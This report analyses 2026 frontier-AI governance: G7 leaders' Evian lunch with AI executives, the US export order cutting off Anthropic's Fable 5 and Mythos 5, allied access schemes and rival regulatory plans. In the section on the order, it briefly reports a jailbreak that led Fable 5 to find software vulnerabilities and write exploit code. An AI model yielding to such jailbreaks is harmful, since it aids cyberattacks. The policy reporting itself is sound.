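India's account is the fullest because it is the text of a speech. In the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026), Modi argues that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are, and that access to frontier models should therefore be "broad and inclusive". In the next sentence, he narrows this to "democratic nations" that need the models to protect their critical infrastructure. He also proposes common standards and testing frameworks, citing civil aviation and shipping as industries where countries have agreed on global rules, and asks that the benefits of AI reach the whole Global South.

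Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented the Hiroshima AI Process as Japan's contribution to trustworthy AI. She called for attention to cybersecurity in finance, telecommunications and electricity, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit. Mark Carney of Canada raised online safety, opportunities for workers and businesses, and "AI sovereignty", according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). Takaichi, Carney and Modi all raised child safety, the only AI-related subject on which the leaders had a finished text.

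Von der Leyen said at the lunch that European use of the best models was in the interest of both the United States and the European Union, and she praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly when they introduce powerful models. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Stargardter, 2026) quotes her explanation of the shared interest: "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected". Her remarks were mild, given that EU citizens had just lost access to two models on American orders.

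Other governments said much less. The German Federal Government's *A strong sign of unity* (2026) has half a sentence on AI, about an agreement on closer cooperation. The British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, mentioned AI only as a field for investment when he reported on the summit to Parliament on 22 June. Trump told a press conference that the meeting had been "excellent" and that AI was "both great and could be bad".

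### The executives' words, and the anonymous accounts

Parts of Altman's speech are public because OpenAI released them. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). He then asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", give impartial analysis of risks and help countries cooperate.

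The request may be sincere, but OpenAI also had something to gain from it. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that the United States would lead such a process and that common standards could help secure "continued access to the frontier models". OpenAI sells those models abroad, so it has good commercial reasons to want both.

Gomez told the Associated Press about urging democracies to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, so that China would not hold second place. Gomez said of the meeting, "I think the consensus was we need something".

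The rest comes largely from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. POLITICO drew on interviews with and readouts from five attendees. Two of them said Trump reminisced about an uncle who had been an engineer at MIT and digressed to the ceasefire with Iran. According to one participant's notes, China came up several times, and POLITICO concluded that leaders and executives had united around keeping China at bay.

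Some on-the-record statements support that conclusion. Riparbelli told POLITICO that the G7 and its allies had to band together to win the AI race, and Macron spoke publicly of keeping frontier models away from "authoritarian regimes". The Japanese, Canadian and Indian accounts of the session do not mention China, though governments often leave a rival's name out of such documents. China was probably a theme, but one person's notes cannot establish how many of the 26 leaders and executives shared the view or how strongly they held it.

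Accounts also seem to differ on how the lunch dealt with the order against Anthropic. Mensch said on the record that nobody had addressed the suspension "head-on". Macron, asked whether G7 countries had pressed Trump to restore access, described making a forceful plea. Both can be true, because Macron had other occasions to make it. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported separate talks with Amodei about access through "trusted partners", which the leaders also discussed. Modi did raise access in his speech, but without naming Anthropic or the United States.

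### What the leaders put in writing

The leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking. None is about AI alone, although the G7 had devoted a statement to it at Kananaskis the year before.

The only passage on frontier models is one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported. In it the leaders make three requests:

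- Finance ministers and central bank governors are "to further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks arising from artificial intelligence", including those for banks, productivity and jobs. They are to do so in coordination with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and tech companies.
- The G7 cyber expert group, a body that works on the security of the financial system, is to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", but only "as appropriate".
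- Cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups receive encouragement to talk to each other more.

The leaders set no deadline and did not ask for a report. They gave the work to finance officials, which suggests that their most pressing worry was an attack on banks. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the digital ministers who had written it appear in the paragraph. The leaders also did not ask developers to test or withhold a model.

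The lunch probably had little influence on this wording. Sherpas negotiate such texts over months, and the leaders published theirs on the day of the lunch. The paragraph reads like a compromise that officials had reached beforehand.

Bitter's commentary makes the leaders' agreement sound stronger. It says they "unanimously agreed" to the sharing of data, "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The second quotation comes from the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), not the growth statement, and Bitter left out the beginning and end of the sentence. In the full sentence, the leaders observe that research and policymaking *benefit from* such evaluations and standards, and the stated purpose is to measure the "impact on minors' safety". They add only that they will work with others to support this research. A reader of the commentary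 could easily think that the G7 had promised common testing of frontier models in general.

The call on minors is nevertheless closer to an instruction to AI companies than anything in the growth statement, though it covers only one group of users. The leaders say it is important for chatbot providers to build in default safety settings for children, including parental controls and ways of checking a user's age, and to do so "in a timely manner". They also ask ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026.

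At the closing press conference, Macron announced the most ambitious result of the day, a "platform" on which a number of democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they knew about security risks. Ministers were to complete the work in September. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," Macron said. The agreement was oral and appears in neither text, and the participants described it differently. Macron did not say who would lead the platform, while Lehane expected the United States to do so.

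### A new seat, or a consultation

*Évian 2026* (2026), by the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, treats the lunch as a change in who conducts diplomacy and describes the executives as "quasi-diplomatic players, almost on a level with national leaders". Behram's *The Company They Keep* (2026) argues that governments that had recently treated the executives as subjects of regulation were now courting them as guests.

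There is good evidence that leaders courted the AI companies. Macron talked with Amodei separately and planned meetings with OpenAI and Meta, much as a host does with visiting heads of government. The largest developers also had more to bargain with than a business federation, since every other country present wanted their models. The leaders' paragraph also gives tech companies a small written role, listing them among those finance ministers should work with.

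A change in what governments decided would be stronger evidence of the executives' influence. Macron's platform resembles the forum that Altman had asked for at most a few hours earlier. But on 15 June von der Leyen had called for G7 cooperation on testing frontier models, which she compared to safety checks on aeroplanes and medical devices (The Brussels Times, *EU-China trade deficit hits €360b, Von der Leyen alarms at G7 summit*, 2026). Modi also came to the lunch with a similar proposal, so the platform cannot be credited to OpenAI.

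The idea that the executives were near-equals of national leaders is harder to defend. Anthropic had obeyed the American order despite disputing the grounds for it, and Amodei sat opposite Trump while the two sides were still negotiating. Equal speaking time at the lunch would have given each of the 26 leaders and executives only a little over four minutes. The Policy Center concedes that the meeting created no formal institutional arrangements.

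The record of 17 June therefore fits a consultation better than a new diplomatic role for the companies. The executives could argue, but they had no vote, and the leaders did not have to act on what they heard. The executives also gave up almost nothing for a lunch of nearly two hours with some of the world's most powerful politicians. Neither of the Evian texts on AI contains a pledge by any company, whereas Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted commitments at the White House in July 2023.

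Summit sessions with chief executives may not become regular. After Deauville, 15 years passed before another summit included one, and the United States will decide whom to invite to the next summit.

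## Control over access to American models

The US Commerce Department issued the order that overshadowed the Evian lunch, which shut out the citizens of every country at the table except the United States. The order worked because customers of a frontier model usually have no copy of it. They send requests over the internet to servers that the developer controls, and the developer can refuse those requests. A government with power over the developer can therefore cut off users anywhere in the world within hours, unless they have already downloaded the model's weights.

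### How using a model came to count as an export

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian technology that also has military uses. Under federal regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*), releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". A Californian company that shows controlled chip designs to a Japanese engineer in its own office may need a licence, just as it would to send the designs to Japan. As BIS explains in *What is a deemed export?*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain kinds of protected status.

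BIS normally sets controls in published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that particular exports now need a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

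The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter on 12 June ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He made no exception for allies. The Miami Herald quoted his threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, or remote use of one as an export.

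Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. The second ground is an odd basis for keeping a model from Canadians or Germans.

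A bigger weakness is that using a model may not be an export. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who type a prompt get a reply but never see the model's weights, architecture or code. The government's best answer is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of replies. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

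Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government, arguing that a model's replies might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But Rozenshtein wrote that a day before Bloomberg published the letter, which applies to the two models rather than to particular replies.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the order a week later, which probably spared it from defending its reading of the law in court. Doubts about the law had not helped foreign users, because Anthropic obeyed within hours, as a company facing criminal penalties has good reason to do even if it plans to dispute the order later.

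### From shutdown to restored access

Anthropic had released the two models, which share one underlying model, three days before the order. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was for selected members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find flaws in their own software. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

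| Date (2026) | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Partial clearance | No customers | Listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Department lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
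| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |
| 10 September | European Commission confirms access for an EU agency | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations and the EU agency, at least |

Lutnick did not explain in his letter what had alarmed the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

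Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that the government reluctantly used export control as a last resort against a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon.

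Anthropic replied on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every company, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

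Anthropic's later tests support its view of the Amazon report. Every other model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, so keeping foreigners off Fable 5 would have done little against that danger. The tests do not rule out a broader jailbreak that unlocks everything Mythos 5 can do, and Anthropic thinks people will probably find such jailbreaks eventually. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but outsiders have had to judge the dispute mostly from Anthropic's results.

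In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). The partners were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Their foreign employees could use the model too. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 to look for flaws at an approved American power company, but not at a French one. Lutnick named the partners in an annex and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

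The department lifted the controls on both models four days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless requests more often. None of these conditions concerned access for allies.

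### The request about GPT-5.6

The US government also restricted a model that month without issuing an order. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

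OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day of the partial clearance for Mythos 5. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to making such a process the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, defenders and "global partners". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the US government, then did more testing, and OpenAI announced a general launch for 9 July.

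A White House official denied that the company had needed clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official wrote in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official pointed to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving access to trusted partners, whom developers and officials choose together.

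The president added that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing models. This limits only that section and leaves export control law unchanged. Kessler, asked by a congressman whether the government could make the next developer come forward, answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. After June, a developer could hardly assume it was free to ignore a White House request.

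### The trusted partners scheme

The Evian summit opened three days after the order against Anthropic. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that, on the sidelines of the first dinner, several delegates talked with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the order's ban on foreigners. The Reuters report relies on three anonymous diplomatic sources, one of whom said the partners could be countries or companies. The next day Stargardter reported that the purpose was to let partners build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China.

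Neither Reuters report gives criteria for trust or names who would apply them. Because the scheme was an exemption from an American ban, Washington would almost certainly have decided whom to trust, as it did when Lutnick drew up the annex of 26 June. That annex used the same name for its beneficiaries, but it covered American organisations and their staff and did not put the Evian idea into practice.

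There is no good evidence that the United States ever set up the scheme for foreign governments. One of the diplomats had said not to expect a statement about it at Evian, and the leaders' paragraph on frontier models does not mention it. Two weeks later the department withdrew the ban, so foreign governments no longer needed an exemption. Foreign organisations still did not get Mythos 5 at once. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give it to them, but wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for international partners.

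Anthropic had been more open with access before the order. On 2 June, after consulting the US government and others, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* cites a company statement that selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including some in health care, power and water, had received access to Mythos. These organisations had the earlier version, Mythos Preview, which the order did not name.

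The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is the best-documented case of what happened without a scheme. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency would join Project Glasswing. Anthropic and ENISA then had to agree on secure access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA therefore seems to have lost an offer of access in June, not a model it was already using.

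By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5, following discussions between Anthropic and the European Commission (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). OpenAI had given it GPT-5.6-Cyber and the newer GPT-6 Astra. But it did not have Anthropic's latest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine. The Commission and ENISA are also working on a European plan for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The plan may settle how Europeans handle the models they receive, but it cannot oblige an American company to supply them. Neither side appears to have published the terms of ENISA's access to Mythos 5, so it is unclear whether the US government helped set them.

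### Britain's place in the queue

Britain started from a stronger position than the EU. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had for years tested leading developers' models before release under voluntary arrangements. It had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had approached OpenAI in June, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

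A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The concern is reasonable, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in American networks, each additional organisation with access adds some risk until someone fixes the flaws. But the British testers also look for weaknesses in the models' safeguards, and a delay could leave them less time to find any before launch.

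The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the request was existing policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's work on Fable 5, unless American testers had gone first. Anthropic appears to have complied in September, when it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to the institute.

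On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the institute early access. Representatives of Trump and the two companies had not yet responded to Reuters when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). At that point, the Telegraph's report was the only public evidence of the reversal, and it left unclear whether American testers would still go first.

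### What allies had to bargain with

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off the models a "kill switch". *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes that the June order was aimed at Europe. It argues that export control was probably the only legal tool immediately available, and that Americans lost access to the models too. That explanation of the motive is convincing, but it offers allies little reassurance, because the tool made no distinction between Canada and China. The September request, by contrast, did single out an ally's institute.

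Allies' best argument was commercial. Macron said at Evian that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could turn it off at any moment, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban might shake confidence in the whole US industry. The order lasted 18 days, which is consistent with Washington feeling this pressure but doesn't establish whether complaints from abroad made any difference. Lutnick credited Anthropic's concessions in his letters, and American customers and investors also wanted the models back.

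Supply chains could have given European governments another source of influence. In late June the EU and several of these governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals, while Washington was still restricting their access to American models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes both policies operating at the same time. If the Europeans asked for access in exchange for joining, they had won no publicly known concessions by then.

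A Commission spokesperson said the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a substitute while it negotiated with Anthropic. Competition between American developers gives foreign governments some choice, but only while the US government leaves at least one supplier unrestricted. In the last days of June, the US government was restricting the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Britain could also offer skilled testing, which was useful to the United States. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that keeping foreign safety institutes away from models weakens the evidence everyone needs in a shared crisis. This may help explain why the administration reportedly relented in October, although the Reuters account gives no reason.

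Neither episode settled whether allies can count on an exemption next time. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The executive order of 2 June gives foreign governments no role in choosing who gets early access, and it does not list any country whose access is safe.

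## The case for a US-led coalition, and the case against

In 2026 no US ally had a guaranteed right to use American frontier models. At the Evian lunch, executives whose companies build those models proposed a US-led coalition of democracies that would set common rules for AI and share models and chips that China could not have. The coalition might give allies that right.

### What the executives proposed

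The lunch took place behind closed doors, and the main account of the proposal comes from two people who spoke to CNBC anonymously. They said Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, while Altman asked for an international forum on testing (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). A CNBC source also said Amodei's list of areas for cooperation included "structured access" to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excluded China, and joint work against cyber attacks and bioterrorism (repeated in PYMNTS, 2026, *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*).

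Reports disagree about who called for the coalition. PYMNTS credits the heads of all three companies, but Quartz (2026) names only Amodei and Hassabis, and Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credits Altman with the forum. Altman's forum was more likely a separate proposal, because the passages reporters quoted from his speech mention neither American leadership nor China. The two proposals soon became more alike, since Lehane said that afternoon that the United States would lead the forum, and Altman was calling it "US-led" two weeks later. Altman had already asked for a US-led global coalition against authoritarian AI in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

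In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler quotes Hassabis asking for "a U.S.-led standards body" that works closely with "the international democratic community". Hassabis may have wanted something narrower than Amodei, since a body that writes tests doesn't need to control trade in chips.

Amodei had published a full version of the proposal on 10 June, a week before the lunch, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits of AI among themselves, defend one another against AI-assisted attacks and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies, then admit other countries willing to meet its standards as the benefits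 of joining and the disadvantages of staying out grew. Amodei does not name a leader in the essay, and writes that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". The idea that Washington would lead comes from accounts of the lunch.

Amodei first described the plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he called it an "entente strategy". In that version, democracies would secure the supply chain, slow their adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported them. The 2026 version keeps this bargain and adds shared safety rules and conditions of membership.

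### Three plans for regulating frontier models

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulation between 10 June and 14 July 2026. Amodei bases his on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Any AI model above a set threshold of computing power would have to pass a qualified third party's tests for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and an action by the Commerce Department two days after he published the plan gave Anthropic reason to want this protection.

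Altman's plan, which appeared in the Financial Times on 1 July, centres on an international forum. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards, analyse the dangers of AI and supply the technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". One of Altman's models is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957 to police civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. OpenAI had published a separate testing framework in early June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in that framework cannot block a release, and policymakers would still have to build most of what it needs to work.

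Hassabis models his proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American brokers under federal supervision. An AI equivalent would classify models as frontier by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

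| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | An evaluator, under OpenAI's June framework; the forum sets international standards | A standards body funded mostly by industry, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who can block a release | The government, from the start | Not the evaluator, though the forum could deny access to those who break the rules | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market |
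| America's role | Regulates its own developers and joins other democracies in a coalition | Leads the forum | Founds the body and starts the testing |
| Other countries' role | Coordinate their rules and share chips, as coalition members | Take part, follow the rules and receive access | Reach a consensus on shared standards later |
| China's role | Target of chip controls, and a member only if it met the coalition's standards | Unclear, though the IAEA has rivals as members | No special role; Chinese models could face the same tests |

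Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the three executives' proposals as "remarkably similar prescriptions". All three want someone outside the company to examine a model before its public release. They differ more on China, since only Amodei's proposal excludes rivals by design. Altman's position is less clear, because his comparison to the IAEA suggests a forum that includes rivals, but OpenAI wrote in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal testing would help build a "US-led democratic AI stack".

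Amodei and Hassabis also give no foreign government a say in whether an American company may release a model. Altman's forum might provide one, since its purposes include serving as "a governance mechanism over the labs".

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a US-led coalition rests on five claims:

1. The best models, and the chips needed to build them, come from the United States and its allies.
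2. The dangers of misuse call for shared tests and limits on access.
3. A lead for democracies over China is valuable, and they can keep it.
4. Washington will lead reliably.
5. The benefits of membership will draw other countries in.

Each claim supports a different part of the plan. If the first is wrong, the coalition has little to offer members or withhold from outsiders. If the fourth is wrong, allies could accept American rules and still lose access to the models.

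### How long the lead is

The claim about chips is the best supported of the five. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI showing that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. American allies and partners control parts of the supply chain that Washington could not easily replace. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the majority of the most advanced chips.

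The lead in models is much shorter. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described it as reaching frontier-level performance. The researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the ability that most worried governments that year.

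These estimates weaken Amodei's argument for the military value of a lead. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Raschka's estimate of three months is a twelfth of that. A coalition cannot withhold an ability once people can download a model that has it, so on these estimates its limits on access to any one model would matter for about half a year.

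Supporters have two good replies. The first is that the gap could grow. On 27 July Amodei called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, better protection would slow them down, but it is uncertain how much of their progress comes from this. The second is that American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so a comparison of public models may understate their lead.

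Another argument is that a lead of a few months can be enough for defence. If a new model can find flaws in banking software, banks need to use it before attackers get something equally good, and half a year gives them useful time for repairs. But this is a better argument for giving many defenders early access, including foreign ones, than for a lasting attempt to keep the technology from China.

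### Shared tests and limits on access

The case for shared tests is strong even without a coalition. Amodei argues that compatible rules would be easier for companies and would let regulators learn from one another. A developer that must pass seven different tests for biological weapons risk will spend more on paperwork than one that must pass a single good test, and its models probably won't be any safer.

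Dangerous models can come from outside the coalition. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Ryan argues that a closed group would struggle to provide two things that rules on such risks need: inspectors who can see what is happening wherever the danger is, and some part in writing the rules for the countries expected to comply.

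Inspection would be hard even among members, because developers train frontier models inside data centres, where outsiders can see little. Ryan acknowledges that inspection has a poor record, citing the 2001 collapse of talks on verifying the biological weapons ban after the United States rejected the draft, but sees this as a reason to begin early. A supporter of the coalition could instead conclude that governments should start with the companies they can already regulate rather than wait for a worldwide agreement.

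Hassabis's plan would reach some foreign developers, because it could apply to any frontier model in the US market "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to submit its model. The rule would have less effect on a model whose weights are already public. American cloud companies might have to stop offering it, but people outside the US could keep using their copies.

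Some leading companies oppose limits on access altogether. In July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open models give American developers and defenders more tools. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that wide access protects against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Both have commercial reasons to favour openness. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to almost everyone who runs a model. Their argument is still serious for cyber defence, where a small hospital needs good tools as much as a large bank does. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because defenders cannot protect a population as quickly as they can repair software.

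### Leaving China out

Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead because powerful AI may become the main source of military and economic strength, and because it may allow an autocracy to watch and control its people so thoroughly that they can never remove it. Anthropic has made this argument for some time. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, said that decisions made now would determine whether such systems are "built in democracies with rule of law or in authoritarian states".

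The fear of permanent repression is worth taking seriously even if the military comparison is exaggerated. But denying chips to China would not stop surveillance that uses models Chinese developers already have. Chip controls might delay more capable systems, which is a smaller benefit than preventing AI-assisted repression.

Excluding China could also make the technology more dangerous for everyone. Hassabis writes that developers are in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that progress is outpacing their understanding of what they build. A government that expects its rivals to use AI for military superiority has a reason to cut corners on safety. Coalition members would face the same pressure. If Hassabis's standards body asked American developers to slow down, they would worry about Chinese companies overtaking them, and with a three-month lead they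 could not pause for long.

In late July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control. Such tools seem unlikely to work for long without China.

Ryan uses nuclear history to make a similar point. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but proposes an alliance and leaves out the institutions that governments designed for "rivals as well as friends", such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections.

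The best reply is that a coalition could come first and a global agreement later. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join, and a group with better chips and models would have more to offer China in a negotiation. A longer lead would also let democracies slow down without falling behind. Nuclear history partly supports this view, because the United States and the Soviet Union reached their agreements while each was trying to keep the other from gaining an advantage.

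The disagreement over a US-led coalition depends largely on how China responds to being denied chips. It may fall behind and become more willing to bargain, or it may build its own supply chain and lose interest in rules written by others. Amodei credits export controls with much of the American lead. Yet Moonshot built Kimi K3 while those controls were in force, which could mean either that they let too many chips through or that such controls cannot hold China back.

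A government could restrict chips and still talk to Beijing about testing, accidents and ways to verify a pause. Doing both would avoid the worst harm of excluding China and is compatible with Amodei's argument, though he does not propose such talks in his essay.

### Whether Washington would lead reliably

The June export order is evidence against relying on the United States, since the Commerce Department applied it to allies and adversaries alike. Amodei's coalition would not have prevented the order, because if each member keeps full authority over its own affairs, the United States could still cut off the others. Allies would need specific protections, such as a right to notice before a suspension or an exemption for hospitals and power companies.

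The US government also had little of the testing system it would be leading others to adopt. Tanner and colleagues note that Trump's executive order of 2 June does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of early access, and gives a consulting role to the US standards institute, whose AI centre tests models. The order's framework also does not let the government block a release, as Amodei's plan would.

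Another problem is that the United States would have to change its own laws to meet Amodei's conditions for joining the coalition it was supposed to lead. Members would need safeguards like those the essay recommends against state abuse of AI, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and an end to the bulk analysis of personal data that agencies buy from companies. By Amodei's account, American law still allows this bulk analysis.

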